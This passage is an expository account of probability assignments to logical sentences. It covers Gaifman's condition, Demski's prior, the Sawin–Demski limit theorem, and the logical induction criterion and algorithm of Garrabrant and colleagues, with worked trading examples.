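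$$P(\forall x\, \psi(x) \mid \psi(0) \wedge \cdots \wedge \psi(n)) = \frac{P(\forall x\, \psi(x))}{P(\psi(0) \wedge \cdots \wedge \psi(n))}.$$

Suppose the general claim starts with probability 0.1. Under Gaifman's condition, the denominator falls towards 0.1 as $n$ grows. The claim's probability is 0.5 when the denominator reaches 0.2, and about 0.91 when it reaches 0.11. Without the condition, the denominator might never fall below 0.15, if the agent keeps a weight of 0.05 on models where the only counterexamples are extra elements. The claim's probability could then never exceed two-thirds, however many instances the agent saw.

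This kind of learning also requires the general claim to start with a positive probability, since conditioning cannot raise a probability of zero. Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, therefore look for an assignment that satisfies Gaifman's condition and is also non-dogmatic. In the strong sense, a non-dogmatic assignment gives positive probability to every sentence that is true in some model. This conflicts with Gaifman's condition, which gives probability 0 to "Some number encodes a proof of 0 = 1" even though that sentence is true in some models of Peano arithmetic.

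Hutter and colleagues show that a weaker requirement is compatible with Gaifman's condition. Roughly, a sentence must get positive probability if it is true in some model where every false universal claim has a counterexample that the language can name. A mixture of such models satisfies both conditions. To construct it, we can list all the sentences that are true in at least one such model, choose one such model for each, and give the chosen models weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, scaled to sum to 1 if the list is finite. Each sentence on the list then has positive probability. A bounded reasoner can't use this mixture directly, because no algorithm can determine which sentences belong on the list.

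### Building a theory from random sentences

Demski's 2012 prior drops Gaifman's condition so that a computer can approximate the prior. A random process builds a theory by drawing sentences one at a time, with shorter sentences generally more likely. It discards any sentence that contradicts those already in the theory and adds the rest. The process never stops, and the probability of a sentence is the chance that it is eventually added.

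In a miniature version, the generator draws from only five sentences, each equally likely each time. The chance that the theory will contain $A$ depends on the first sentence drawn.

| First sentence | Chance that $A$ is in the theory | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| $A$ | 1 | $A$ is already there |
| not $A$ | 0 | $A$ would contradict it |
| $B$ | 1/2 | $A$ and "not $A$" are equally likely to come first |
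| not $B$ | 1/3 | "not $A$" and "if $A$ then $B$" would each exclude $A$ |
| if $A$ then $B$ | 3/8 | the next new sentence is $A$, "not $A$", $B$ or "not $B$", giving chances of 1, 0, 1/2 and 0 |

The average of the five chances is 53/120, so $A$ has a probability of about 0.44. An agent that accepts "if $A$ then $B$" from the start needs only the last row. This agent gives $A$ a probability of 3/8 and, by a similar calculation, gives $B$ a probability of 5/8, so it satisfies $P(A) \leq P(B)$.

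In the full version, the generator can produce any sentence, which makes the prior coherent. If the theory never contradicts a sentence, the generator is certain to draw that sentence eventually, and the process will add it. Provable sentences therefore get probability 1. If $A$ implies $B$ and the theory contains $A$, the process can't add anything that contradicts $B$, so it will eventually add $B$ too. This makes $B$ at least as probable as $A$.

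No algorithm can always tell whether a new sentence contradicts the earlier ones, so a computer cannot run this process exactly. To estimate the probability of $A$, Demski's approximation builds many random theories, stopping each one when it contains either $A$ or "not $A$". After adding a sentence, it searches for a contradiction for a time $t$ and removes the sentence if it finds one. It increases $t$ with each new theory and counts how many theories contain $A$. A long enough search finds any contradiction, so the share of inconsistent theories shrinks and the proportion containing $A$ approaches the correct probability.

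At any finite time, the estimate for a sentence whose proof is too long to find depends on how well the sentence fits with the other sentences, just as it does for an unprovable one. This is sensible for a bounded reasoner. However, Demski acknowledges that seeing more instances of a general claim does not raise its probability to 1. The random theory may contain every instance together with "there is a counterexample", since the counterexample could be an extra element that none of the instances covers.

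The prior also handles statistics badly. In notes on logical priors, Jeremy Hahn proposes that if an agent learns that 90 per cent of a long list of sentences are true, it should give each one a probability of about 0.9, unless logic dictates otherwise. He reports that the priors of Demski and of Hutter and colleagues do not meet this condition. Suppose 90 per cent of the numbers up to $10^{100}$ have some property $Q$, and $n$ is a number in that range with a short description but no easy test for $Q$. Demski's prior gives "$n$ has $Q$" a probability of about 0.5, because the generator draws that sentence and its negation about equally often and both are consistent with the statistic.

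*An Untrollable Mathematician* describes Sam Eisenstat's variant, which solves the trolling problem. Each new sentence need only be consistent with the earlier ones in propositional logic, which a computer can check. The agent treats the random sequence as the order in which it will see sentences proved, and conditions on the proofs it has seen so far. If those proofs do not rule out a sentence φ by propositional logic, the next sentence is φ with at least the probability that the generator gives φ. No selection of proofs can therefore push φ's probability below that figure while φ remains possible. The probabilities also converge to a coherent distribution.

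### Why no computation can approach Gaifman's condition

Demski's prior falls short on universal claims, but repairing it would bring a different problem. In July 2013 Will Sawin and Demski proved a theorem about this at a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley. MIRI's *New report* (2014) announced the result. It concerns two kinds of sentence:

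- A $\Pi_1$ sentence says that every number has some property that a computer can check. An example is Goldbach's conjecture.
- A $\Pi_2$ sentence says that for every number $m$ there is a number $n$ such that $m$ and $n$ stand in some relation that a computer can check. An example is the twin prime conjecture, which says that for every $m$ there is a pair of primes above $m$ that differ by two.

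Suppose a program computes probabilities $P_1, P_2, P_3, \ldots$ at successive stages, and these settle down to a limit $P$. Sawin and Demski showed that if $P$ gives probability 1 to true $\Pi_1$ sentences and meets some plausible coherence conditions, it must give arbitrarily low probabilities to some short, true $\Pi_2$ sentences. A self-referential sentence shows why:

1. Every false $\Pi_2$ sentence has a limit of 0. If it is false, then for some $m$ there is no suitable $n$. "There is no suitable $n$ for this $m$" is a true $\Pi_1$ sentence, so its probability is 1, and it contradicts the $\Pi_2$ sentence.
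2. Gödel's methods make it possible to construct a sentence φ that is equivalent to "$P_n(\varphi)$ is below 0.01 at infinitely many stages". This is a $\Pi_2$ sentence, because it says that after every stage $m$ there is a later stage $n$ at which the program gives φ less than 0.01.
3. If φ were false, $P_n(\varphi)$ would stay at 0.01 or higher from some stage on, so its limit could not be 0. This contradicts step 1, so φ is true.
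4. Since φ is true, $P_n(\varphi)$ keeps returning below 0.01, and its limit is at most 0.01.

The same argument works for any positive number in place of 0.01, and φ need not be much longer than the program. So an agent that comes to believe every true claim like Goldbach's conjecture will also come to disbelieve some true claims of the next level of complexity.

Gaifman's condition gives probability 1 to every true $\Pi_1$ sentence, because arithmetic proves all its instances. Each instance of a true $\Pi_2$ sentence is also provable, because a computer search can find an $n$ that satisfies it, so the $\Pi_2$ sentence gets probability 1 too. Sawin and Demski proved that no computable sequence can converge to such an assignment. Garrabrant and colleagues cite this theorem to show that the proposal of Hutter and colleagues has no computable approximation.

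### Tarski's theorem and a stronger limit

Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, prove that Gaifman's condition rules out far more than computer programs. They start from two demands Hilary Putnam made of inductive logic, which aims to assign probabilities to hypotheses in a formal language. The language should be rich enough to express scientific hypotheses, and a reasoner should be able to access the probabilities, ideally by computing them.

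In 1982 Gaifman and Marc Snir set out a framework for such a language. They added empirical terms, as in "the $n$th swan is white", to the language of arithmetic, and interpreted the arithmetical part as being about the ordinary numbers. Their probabilities satisfy Gaifman's condition and two further axioms. The first is that a sentence has probability 1 if it is true under every interpretation of the empirical terms. The second is that if φ and ψ cannot both be true, the probability of "φ or ψ" is the sum of their probabilities.

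Mercier and colleagues show that no formula of arithmetic can define such an assignment. Definability is a much weaker requirement than computability. For example, a formula can define the set of programs that eventually stop, although no algorithm can decide whether any given program belongs to it. The proof uses Alfred Tarski's theorem that, when sentences are encoded as numbers, no arithmetical formula picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. If one did, there would be a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not true", which would be true exactly if it were not. In Gaifman and Snir's framework, every true sentence of arithmetic has probability 1 and every false one has probability 0. A formula that defined the probabilities could therefore be used to define truth as having probability 1, which Tarski's theorem rules out.

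Gaifman and Snir knew of this difficulty and proposed calling an assignment definable if a formula defines its values on simple empirical sentences, such as "the 50th swan is white", and on combinations of these with "not", "and" and "or". Those values determine all the others. Mercier and colleagues object that these sentences contain no arithmetic beyond the names of numbers, so the proposal gives up the rich language that Putnam wanted.

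Another response is to give automatic certainty only to the theorems of Peano arithmetic, not to every arithmetical truth. This makes no difference if Gaifman's condition stays. Suppose a sentence says that some number has a property that a computer can check. If the sentence is true, a computer can find an example, so arithmetic proves the sentence and its probability is 1. If it is false, arithmetic refutes each instance, and Gaifman's condition makes the probability 0. The same reasoning then applies to sentences with one more "for every" or "there is", and so on, so every arithmetical sentence gets 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. An agent that satisfied Gaifman's condition would therefore have no logical uncertainty about arithmetic, and would know from the outset whether the twin prime conjecture is true.

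### What remains without Gaifman's condition

Mercier and colleagues therefore drop Gaifman's condition and state the other two axioms in terms of proof:

- If Peano arithmetic proves φ, then $P(\varphi) = 1$.
- If Peano arithmetic proves that φ and ψ are not both true, then $P(\varphi \vee \psi) = P(\varphi) + P(\psi)$.

Some assignments that satisfy these axioms are definable. We can construct one by starting with the theorems of Peano arithmetic and going through a list of all sentences, adding each sentence unless the set so far refutes it, in which case we add its negation. Every sentence in the resulting set gets probability 1, and every other sentence gets 0. An agent with these probabilities could never learn anything by conditioning, so Mercier and colleagues build several such sets from different empirical starting points and average the resulting probabilities.

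A computer can approach the values of such an assignment by repeatedly revising its guesses, but it can never tell how close a guess is. A guess of 0.9 might be almost correct, or might later move to 0.1. Mercier and colleagues compare this with statistical methods, many of which also give correct answers only in the limit. Statisticians often know how fast their methods converge, but there is no comparable guarantee here, and Mercier and colleagues call such probabilities "wholly unsatisfying". A computer can also approach Demski's prior, which is coherent, but his convergence theorem does not establish how long this takes.

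Nor is a better construction possible. Suppose a program could calculate every $P(\varphi)$ to any desired accuracy. It could then build a complete theory as follows:

1. List all the sentences and take them in order. At each point, the sentences already chosen have positive joint probability.
2. For the next sentence φ, at least one of φ and "not φ" must have positive probability together with the sentences already chosen. Calculate both values more and more accurately until one is definitely above zero, and choose that one.
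3. Continue in this way through the list. The chosen sentences never contradict one another, because a contradiction has probability 0. They include every theorem of Peano arithmetic, because the negation of a theorem also has probability 0.

The program would then decide every sentence of arithmetic without contradicting Peano arithmetic. J. Barkley Rosser's 1936 strengthening of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that this is impossible. A program that only produced rising lower bounds converging to the probabilities is also impossible. Since $P(\varphi)$ and $P(\neg\varphi)$ sum to 1, a lower bound on one gives an upper bound on the other, so the program could be used to compute both to any accuracy.

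Probabilities that are coherent and satisfy Gaifman's condition therefore cannot be computed, even in the limit. Without Gaifman's condition, coherent probabilities can be the limit of a computation, but the probabilities at any finite time still cannot be both computable and coherent. A bounded reasoner's probabilities must be computable, so if it has one for every sentence of arithmetic, they are incoherent at every finite time. A theory of such a reasoner has to specify which kinds of incoherence to allow.

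In 2004, Gaifman suggested defining probabilities on only a finite set of sentences and requiring coherence only for deductions that stay within the set. Mercier and colleagues suggest requiring only that an agent can conclude $B$ once it has learned $A$ and has learned that $A$ implies $B$, which is close to Garber's constraint. Like Good's proposal, both limit which implications the agent must respect. They leave open what probability it should give a sentence before it knows any relevant implication. Logical induction instead evaluates the agent by which betting strategies could profit from its incoherence.

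## Logical induction: the criterion and the algorithm

A bookie who knows that $A$ implies $B$ can make at least 20 cents from an agent that prices $A$ at 60 cents and $B$ at 40. The agent loses little if it then corrects its prices, but if it offers the same prices every day, the bookie can keep repeating the trade and the agent's losses grow without limit. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor, all at MIRI, proposed judging a bounded reasoner by whether its losses have a limit. They call a reasoner's sequence of probabilities a logical inductor if no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited money from it at limited risk, and they gave an algorithm that meets this standard.

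*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes the logical induction criterion as a weaker form of the classic condition against Dutch books, which forbids any sure loss. The criterion allows a logical inductor to lose any finite amount.

### Prices and proofs

The reasoner works in days, which are rounds of computation of any length. On day $n$ it gives each sentence φ a price $P_n(\varphi)$ between 0 and 1. This price is the reasoner's probability for φ, and also the dollar amount at which it will buy or sell one share in φ. A share is worth one dollar if φ is true and nothing if φ is false. The sequence $P_1, P_2, P_3, \ldots$ is called a market and must be computable. In the algorithm described below, only finitely many sentences have a price above 0 on any day.

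Garrabrant and colleagues compare a market to a spreadsheet with a row for each sentence and a column for each day. The columns distinguish what the reasoner has worked out by a given day from what it could work out. For example, most people know at once that 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 is even, but they have to count the 1s in a long sum. The spreadsheet shows the reasoner's opinion both before and after it counts.

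The reasoner also has access to a deductive process, which is a computable sequence $D_1 \subseteq D_2 \subseteq D_3 \subseteq \ldots$ of finite sets of sentences. The set $D_n$ contains the sentences proved by day $n$. In the standard example, it consists of every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most $n$ characters. Another example is a database to which mathematicians submit machine-checked proofs. A sentence never leaves the set, but $D_n$ can lack even the one-step consequences of its members.

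### Worlds that agree with the proofs so far

A trader may hold shares in sentences that nobody has proved or refuted yet. Garrabrant and colleagues value these shares using worlds, each of which assigns true or false to every sentence. A world is propositionally consistent if its assignments obey the truth tables for "not", "and", "or" and "if". Any sentence not built from other sentences with these words is an atom, so a sentence that begins "there is a number such that" is an atom, however complicated the rest is.

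The plausible worlds on day $n$, written $\mathcal{PC}(D_n)$, are the propositionally consistent worlds in which every sentence in $D_n$ is true. Many of them are mathematically impossible. For example, "the $10^{100}$th digit of π is 7" and "the $10^{100}$th digit of π is 8" are different atoms, and both are true in some plausible worlds until the published theorems rule this out.

Halpern and Pucella suggested a similar approach to knowledge, in which an agent starts with many impossible worlds and discards those that fail a test. In logical induction, the test on day $n$ is whether a world agrees with $D_n$. A computer can run this test for any finite list of sentences by checking truth tables, but no algorithm can determine in general whether a world agrees with everything that Peano arithmetic proves.

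### Traders and a trade without risk

A trader submits an order each day. For each sentence it trades, the order contains a formula for the number of shares to buy, with a negative number meaning a sale. The formula can use any price up to and including the current day's. It combines these prices and fixed fractions by addition, multiplication, taking the larger of two numbers, and a form of division, $1/\max(1, x)$, that never divides by zero. These operations are all continuous, so the number of shares varies continuously with the prices. A trader is efficient if it can write down its formulas for day $n$ in time polynomial in $n$.

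The market always trades at its listed prices. Buying three shares in φ at 0.40 and selling two in ψ at 0.30 costs 1.20 − 0.60 = 0.60 dollars, which is their net value at those prices. A trader can therefore gain only if the prices are wrong in some way.

Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a trader that trades on $\varphi$ and its double negation, $\neg\neg\varphi$. The trader subtracts the price of $\varphi$ from the price of $\neg\neg\varphi$, buys that number of shares in $\varphi$, and sells the same number in $\neg\neg\varphi$. If $\varphi$ is more expensive, the number is negative, so the trader sells $\varphi$ and buys $\neg\neg\varphi$.

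Suppose φ costs 0.40 and $\neg\neg\varphi$ costs 0.55. The difference is 0.15, so the trader buys 0.15 of a share in φ for 6 cents and sells 0.15 of a share in $\neg\neg\varphi$ for 8.25 cents. This leaves it with 2.25 cents in cash. Amounts in the table are in cents.

| World | Cash | Value of shares in φ | Owed on $\neg\neg\varphi$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ true | 2.25 | 15 | −15 | 2.25 |
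| φ false | 2.25 | 0 | 0 | 2.25 |

The trader makes 2.25 cents in every propositionally consistent world, because φ and $\neg\neg\varphi$ always have the same truth value. This profit does not depend on whether φ is true or what φ means.

If the prices never change, the trader's profit passes one dollar on day 45 and keeps growing. If the gap between the prices is instead $1/n$ on day $n$, the trader makes $1/n^2$ dollars that day and less than 1.65 dollars in total. But another trader could multiply each order by $n$ and make $1/n$ dollars on day $n$, so its total profit would grow without limit. The market must therefore close the gap quickly, not just eventually, to be safe from every efficient trader.

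### Exploitation and the criterion

A trader's net worth in a world is its cash plus the value of its shares there. If $T_i$ is the trade it makes on day $i$, its net worth in $W$ after day $n$ is the value that $W$ gives to $T_1 + \cdots + T_n$. The trader exploits the market if the set

$$\left\{\, W(T_1 + \cdots + T_n) \;:\; n \geq 1, \ W \in \mathcal{PC}(D_n) \,\right\}$$

has a lower bound but no upper bound. In other words, its possible losses are limited and its possible gains are not.

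Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.50 every day, a trader buys one share a day, and the deductive process publishes the sentence on day 20. By day 19 the trader has spent 9.50 dollars, and its shares are still worthless in some plausible worlds, so its lowest net worth is −9.50. On day 20 it owns 20 shares that cost 10 dollars and are worth 20 in every remaining plausible world. It gains 50 cents each day after that, so it exploits the market.

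Now suppose the trader buys one share per day, at \$0.50 each, in a sentence that Peano arithmetic neither proves nor refutes. After $n$ days it has gained $n/2$ dollars in some plausible worlds and lost $n/2$ dollars in others. Its possible losses grow without limit, so it does not exploit the market. The lower bound also excludes traders who keep raising their stakes to win back their losses.

Traders can also profit from sentences that the deductive process never settles. In another of the paper's examples, a trader buys ten shares in φ at 0.20 and ten in ψ at 0.30, for 5 dollars in all. Peano arithmetic proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ. Once the deductive process publishes "φ or ψ", in every plausible world at least one of the two is true, so the shares are worth at least 10 dollars, for a profit of at least 5. If the trader can keep buying at these prices, it exploits the market.

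A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, relative to a deductive process, if no efficient trader exploits it. Such a market is called a logical inductor. The main theorem of the 2016 paper is that for every deductive process, some program computes a logical inductor.

The criterion is stricter than a ban on sure losses, because a trader counts as exploiting the market if its gains are unlimited in plausible worlds, even if they are not certain. But it is very lenient over any finite period. No trader can make an infinite amount in a finite time, so a logical inductor could set its prices at random for the first million days. Since the criterion applies to the whole sequence of prices, meeting it does not show that today's prices are any good.

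The logical induction criterion is appealing largely because it implies many desirable properties. Garrabrant and colleagues collected demands that philosophers and mathematicians had made of reasoning under logical uncertainty, and designed the criterion to meet two of them, computability and resistance to Dutch books in practice. They then proved that ten others follow, including coherence in the limit and the ability to learn patterns before proofs confirm them.

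### Why orders must be continuous

A program computes the market's prices, so arithmetic contains sentences about them. One can use Gödel's methods to construct a sentence $\chi_n$ that is true exactly when its own price on day $n$ is below 0.50. Suppose traders could use discontinuous formulas, and one trader buys a share in $\chi_n$ if the price is below 0.50 and sells a share otherwise.

| Price of $\chi_n$ | Truth value of $\chi_n$ | Trader's action | Trader's profit in cents |
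|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | true | buys | 70 |
| 0.49 | true | buys | 51 |
| 0.50 | false | sells | 50 |
| 0.80 | false | sells | 80 |

The trader makes at least 50 cents at any price. Each day has a new sentence of this kind, and the trader can limit its risk by waiting for the deductive process to settle one bet before making another. The trader would exploit every market, so no market could satisfy the criterion.

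A trader with a continuous formula cannot do this. For example, it could buy $50 - 100p$ shares at price $p$, up to a maximum of one share bought or sold, so that it buys a full share at 0.49, sells a full share at 0.51, and does nothing at 0.50. If the market sets the price at 0.50, $\chi_n$ is false and a sale would be profitable, but the trader does not sell at that price. In general, a trader with a continuous formula that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between.

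The restriction amounts to limited precision. As Garrabrant and colleagues put it, traders can see the prices, but sufficiently small changes in price don't affect their behaviour. This limits them little, since a trader's formula can get steeper every day and so approximate a sudden switch arbitrarily closely. The restriction also allows a logical inductor to assign sensible probabilities to statements about its own prices.

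### Setting prices against a single trader

The algorithm has an advantage over the traders because it receives each day's orders as formulas before it sets the prices. It can therefore calculate what a trader would do at any prices and choose prices at which the trader cannot gain.

This is easy if the trader deals in only one sentence. The algorithm chooses a price at which the trader neither buys nor sells, if one exists. If the trader would buy at every price, the algorithm sets the price at 1, so the trader pays a dollar for something worth at most a dollar. If the trader would sell at every price, the algorithm sets the price at 0.

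Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer had already used this method in 2005 and called it defensive forecasting. In their setting, a forecaster gives a probability for one event at a time and then learns the outcome. They showed that if a sceptic's bets depend continuously on the forecast, the forecaster can always choose a probability at which the sceptic gains nothing, whatever happens. Logical induction extends the idea to logically related sentences whose truth the forecaster may learn very late or never. Garrabrant and colleagues also acknowledge a close resemblance to 2012 work by Alina Beygelzimer, John Langford and David Pennock, who used a prediction market as a learning algorithm.

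With several sentences, the order for one may depend on the price of another, so the algorithm cannot set the prices one by one. The proof that suitable prices still exist uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. The possible prices of $m$ sentences form an $m$-dimensional cube, and the theorem states that any continuous function from such a cube to itself leaves at least one point where it is. Let $V(\varphi)$ be a trial price for φ, and let $T_\varphi(V)$ be the number of shares in φ that the trader would buy at the trial prices. The function changes each price to

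$$\max\bigl(0, \ \min(1, \ V(\varphi) + T_\varphi(V))\bigr).$$

Garrabrant and colleagues admit that adding a number of shares to a price is odd, but the function moves prices as the proof requires. It raises the price of anything the trader would buy and lowers the price of anything the trader would sell, within the limits of 0 and 1. If a sentence's price stays the same, the trader either does not trade in it, buys it at 1, or sells it at 0. At a fixed point this is true of every sentence, so the trader cannot gain in any world.

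For the trader that deals in φ and $\neg\neg\varphi$, the fixed points are the pairs of equal prices. If the prices start at 0.40 and 0.55, the function adds 0.15 to the price of φ and subtracts 0.15 from the price of $\neg\neg\varphi$, which gives 0.55 and 0.40. Applying it again gives 0.40 and 0.55, so the prices alternate forever. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists, but repeating the adjustment may never reach one.

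The algorithm therefore searches by brute force through all finite lists of rational prices until it finds one at which the trader's gain on day $n$ is at most $2^{-n}$ dollars in every world. Such a list always exists close to a fixed point because the trader's formulas are continuous. The daily limits are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so the trader's total gain always stays below one dollar.

This search covers every assignment of truth values, including those that make $\varphi$ true and $\neg\neg\varphi$ false. Under such an assignment, the trader in the example would gain 17.25 cents at prices of 0.40 and 0.55. The search could accept those prices on day 1 or day 2, when the allowances are 50 and 25 cents, but not on day 3, when the allowance is 12.5 cents. By day 10, the two prices must be within a tenth of a cent of each other.

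### Limiting each trader's losses

The criterion covers infinitely many traders, and the algorithm combines them into one. It gives each trader a budget, because if it just added up their orders, one trader's losses could offset another's gains. The combined trader might then gain nothing from the market while one of its members exploited it.

Suppose the budget is $b$ dollars. For each plausible world $W$, let $w(W)$ be the trader's net worth there before today's trade and $\ell(W)$ the amount that today's order would lose there. The trader has $b + w(W)$ left to lose in that world. The algorithm multiplies the whole order by

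$$\min_{W \in \mathcal{PC}(D_n)} \ \frac{1}{\max\bigl(1, \ \ell(W) / (b + w(W))\bigr)}.$$

For example, a trader might have a budget of 2 dollars and face two plausible worlds. In one, its net worth is −1.50 and today's order would lose another dollar. The trader has only 50 cents left, so the order must shrink by half. In the other, the trader has a dollar left and the order would lose 1.25, so it must be scaled by 0.8. The algorithm uses the smaller factor and halves the order. The result is still a continuous formula. If the original trader's net worth has ever fallen to $-b$ in a plausible world, the version with budget $b$ stops trading for good.

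A trader that exploits the market has limited possible losses, so a large enough budget never changes its trades. For example, the trader that buys "1 + 1 = 2" every day is never more than 9.50 dollars down, so a budget of 10 dollars is enough.

The search for prices doesn't use the deductive process, so published proofs affect the prices only through these budgets and through anything the traders work out for themselves. Each new theorem removes some plausible worlds, which changes how much the traders can still lose. Traders that keep betting against theorems run out of money and stop influencing the prices, while those that bet on theorems can continue to do so.

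### Combining all the traders

The algorithm also needs a list of all efficient traders, which it builds by listing all pairs of a program and a polynomial $f$. On day $n$, it runs a pair's program for $f(n)$ steps and accepts any valid order produced by then. If there is none, that trader does nothing for the day. The step limit is needed because no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program always finishes in polynomial time. With this limit, the list contains every efficient trader and no others.

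Trader number $k$ joins on day $k$. Let $B_n^{k,b}$ be its order on day $n$ with a budget of $b$ dollars. The combined order is

$$F_n = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \ \sum_{b=1}^{\infty} 2^{-k-b} \, B_n^{k,b}.$$

The second sum is infinite but computable, because once the budget exceeds anything the trader could have lost by day $n$, larger budgets make no difference and the remaining terms form a geometric series. A trader with budget $b$ can lose at most $b$ dollars and has weight $2^{-k-b}$. The sum of $b \cdot 2^{-k-b}$ over all $k$ and $b$ is 2, so the combined trader is never more than 2 dollars down in any plausible world.

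Each day the algorithm does the following:

1. It obtains $D_n$ from the deductive process.
2. It runs the first $n$ traders on the list to get their orders.
3. It applies the budgets and adds the orders together with their weights.
4. It searches for prices at which the combined order gains at most $2^{-n}$ dollars in every world, and adopts them as $P_n$.

### Why no efficient trader can exploit the result

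The proof that these prices satisfy the criterion is short:

1. Suppose an efficient trader exploits the market, and let $k$ be its number on the list. Joining on day $k$ and not on day 1 changes its net worth by a limited amount, so it still exploits the market. For some budget $b$, its trades are the same as without a budget.
2. The combined trader makes the same trades scaled down by $2^{-k-b}$, along with trades from the rest of the list that can lose at most 2 dollars in total. If the exploiting trader's net worth in some plausible world is $G$, the combined trader's net worth there is at least $2^{-k-b} G - 2$.
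3. $G$ can be as large as we like, so the combined trader's net worth has no upper limit.
4. But the search for prices keeps the combined trader's total gain below one dollar in every world. This is a contradiction, so no efficient trader exploits the market.

The same inequality limits how much a trader can make. Since $2^{-k-b} G - 2$ is less than 1, $G$ is less than $3 \cdot 2^{k+b}$. The fifth trader on the list, with a budget of 10 dollars, can make at most 98,304 dollars. For the hundredth trader, with a budget of one dollar, the limit is about $7.6 \times 10^{30}$ dollars. At 50 cents a day, that trader could keep profiting from the same mistake for more than $10^{31}$ days without violating the bound.

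These figures are upper limits, and they depend on weights that Garrabrant and colleagues chose to keep the proof simple. Any positive weights would work if they keep the total possible loss finite, and weights that shrink more slowly would give later traders more influence. Still, the proof shows only that every efficient trader's profits have some finite limit, which may be extremely high.

### What the algorithm costs

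Garrabrant and colleagues state no running time for their algorithm, which they call "underspecified" because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists the traders and the fractions. For a rough sense of scale, suppose the combined trader deals in only ten sentences and the search tries prices in steps of 0.001. There are about $10^{30}$ possible price lists, and the search has to check each one it tries against $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ worlds. The allowance for gains halves every day, so the search needs ever finer steps, and new traders keep adding sentences.

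A cleverer search might be much faster, but no logical inductor for Peano arithmetic can run in polynomial time. If one did, an efficient trader could calculate the day's price of $\chi_n$ and so find out whether $\chi_n$ is true. It could then buy one share if $\chi_n$ is true and sell one if it is false. The number of shares is fixed in advance and doesn't vary with the price, so the order is continuous. The trader would make at least 50 cents each time, as the trader with the sudden switch did, and could limit its risk in the same way. It would therefore exploit the market.

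So a logical inductor, though computable, must take longer to compute its prices than any of the traders it has to withstand. This is awkward for a theory of bounded reasoners, because the theory uses polynomial time as its standard of feasible computation, and no reasoner that meets the criterion runs in polynomial time.

It is also impossible to calculate in advance how long a logical inductor will take to recognise a theorem. Suppose a program could calculate, for any sentence φ and margin ε, a day after which the price of φ stays above $1 - \varepsilon$ if φ is provable. One could then find out whether any sentence φ is provable by running two searches at once. The first looks for a proof of φ. The second tries smaller and smaller margins, looking for a day after the calculated one on which the price is $1 - \varepsilon$ or less. If φ is provable, the first search succeeds. If it is not,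 the second succeeds, because Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of φ then settles at some value below 1. But Church and Turing showed that no algorithm can decide whether any given sentence is provable, so the program cannot exist.

Mercier and colleagues objected to probabilities that a computer can approach without any way to calculate how close it is. Their objection also applies to the probability that a logical inductor assigns to a single sentence. The guarantees that distinguish logical induction from earlier proposals, however, concern sequences of sentences.

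Garrabrant and colleagues do not intend the algorithm for practical use. They compare it to Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction, which weighs every computable hypothesis about a stream of data, favoring simpler ones. No computer can run Solomonoff's method exactly, but many practical methods in statistics and machine learning share its approach of combining the predictions of many experts and giving more weight to the accurate ones. Garrabrant and colleagues hope logical induction will be useful in a similar way. Unlike ordinary experts, its traders don't have to make predictions. The trader in φ and $\neg\neg\varphi$ contributes one small piece of logical knowledge and can ignore everything else.

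### Faster traders, slower traders

The 2017 paper describes the polynomial-time limit on traders as "not crucial to the definition". One could require traders to write their orders for day $n$ in time proportional to $n$ or $n^2$. The market would then have fewer strategies to guard against and could run faster, but it would also respect fewer patterns, making it what Garrabrant and colleagues call a "dumber" inductor.

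In the extreme case, the list might contain only the trader in $\varphi$ and $\neg\neg\varphi$. The market would keep those two prices nearly equal, but it could set both at 0.90 even after the deductive process had refuted $\varphi$, because no trader on the list would profit from the mistake. The market is sure to correct only the kinds of error that some trader on its list can exploit, so removing traders to save time also removes guarantees. The time saved is limited, because the search through price lists and worlds is still exponential in the number of sentences.

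The criterion can be satisfied only if traders are limited in some way. With unlimited computing time, a trader could calculate the price of $\chi_n$ in advance, however slow the market's program was, and would exploit every computable market.

Garrabrant and colleagues also suggest several alternative forms for the orders, such as piecewise-linear formulas. The atoms could be the bits of a webcam image instead of sentences of arithmetic. A process would then publish facts about the image in place of theorems, and the inductor would learn to predict patterns in the video. If some atoms described the image and others were sentences of arithmetic, a single market could handle both empirical and logical uncertainty.

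## What a logical inductor learns about mathematics

The logical induction criterion limits what efficient traders can earn but doesn't explicitly require learning. To show that a logical inductor learns something, Garrabrant and colleagues suppose that it doesn't and describe an efficient trader that would exploit the failure, which the criterion rules out. Their results assume that the axioms, here those of Peano arithmetic, are consistent and that the deductive process eventually publishes every theorem.

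### Prices settle down

The price of every sentence φ converges to a limit, written $P_\infty(\varphi)$. To see why, suppose that the price of φ never settles. There must then be two levels, say 0.40 and 0.60, such that the price falls below the lower one and rises above the higher one infinitely often. A trader can profit by buying low and selling high, but its orders have to vary continuously with the price, so it phases them in:

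- At 0.45 or above, it buys nothing. At 0.40 or below, it buys enough to bring its holding up to one share. In between, it buys a fraction of that amount, which rises steadily as the price falls.
- At 0.55 or below, it sells nothing. At 0.60 or above, it sells its whole holding. In between, it sells a fraction that rises with the price.

The table follows the trader through one swing, starting with no shares and no cash.

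| Price | Trade | Shares held afterwards | Cash afterwards, in cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | buys 0.4 | 0.4 | −17.2 |
| 0.38 | buys 0.6 | 1 | −40.0 |
| 0.50 | none | 1 | −40.0 |
| 0.57 | sells 0.4 | 0.6 | −17.2 |
| 0.62 | sells 0.6 | 0 | 20.0 |

The rest of the proof is as follows:

1. The trader never holds more than one share and never pays more than 45 cents for it, so it can never be more than 45 cents down, whether φ is true or false.
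2. Whenever the price drops below 0.40, the trader ends the day with a full share, and whenever it rises above 0.60, the trader ends with none. It therefore completes infinitely many swings and makes at least 10 cents on each.
3. Its formula for day $n$ repeats the same short rule $n$ times, so it can write the formula in polynomial time.
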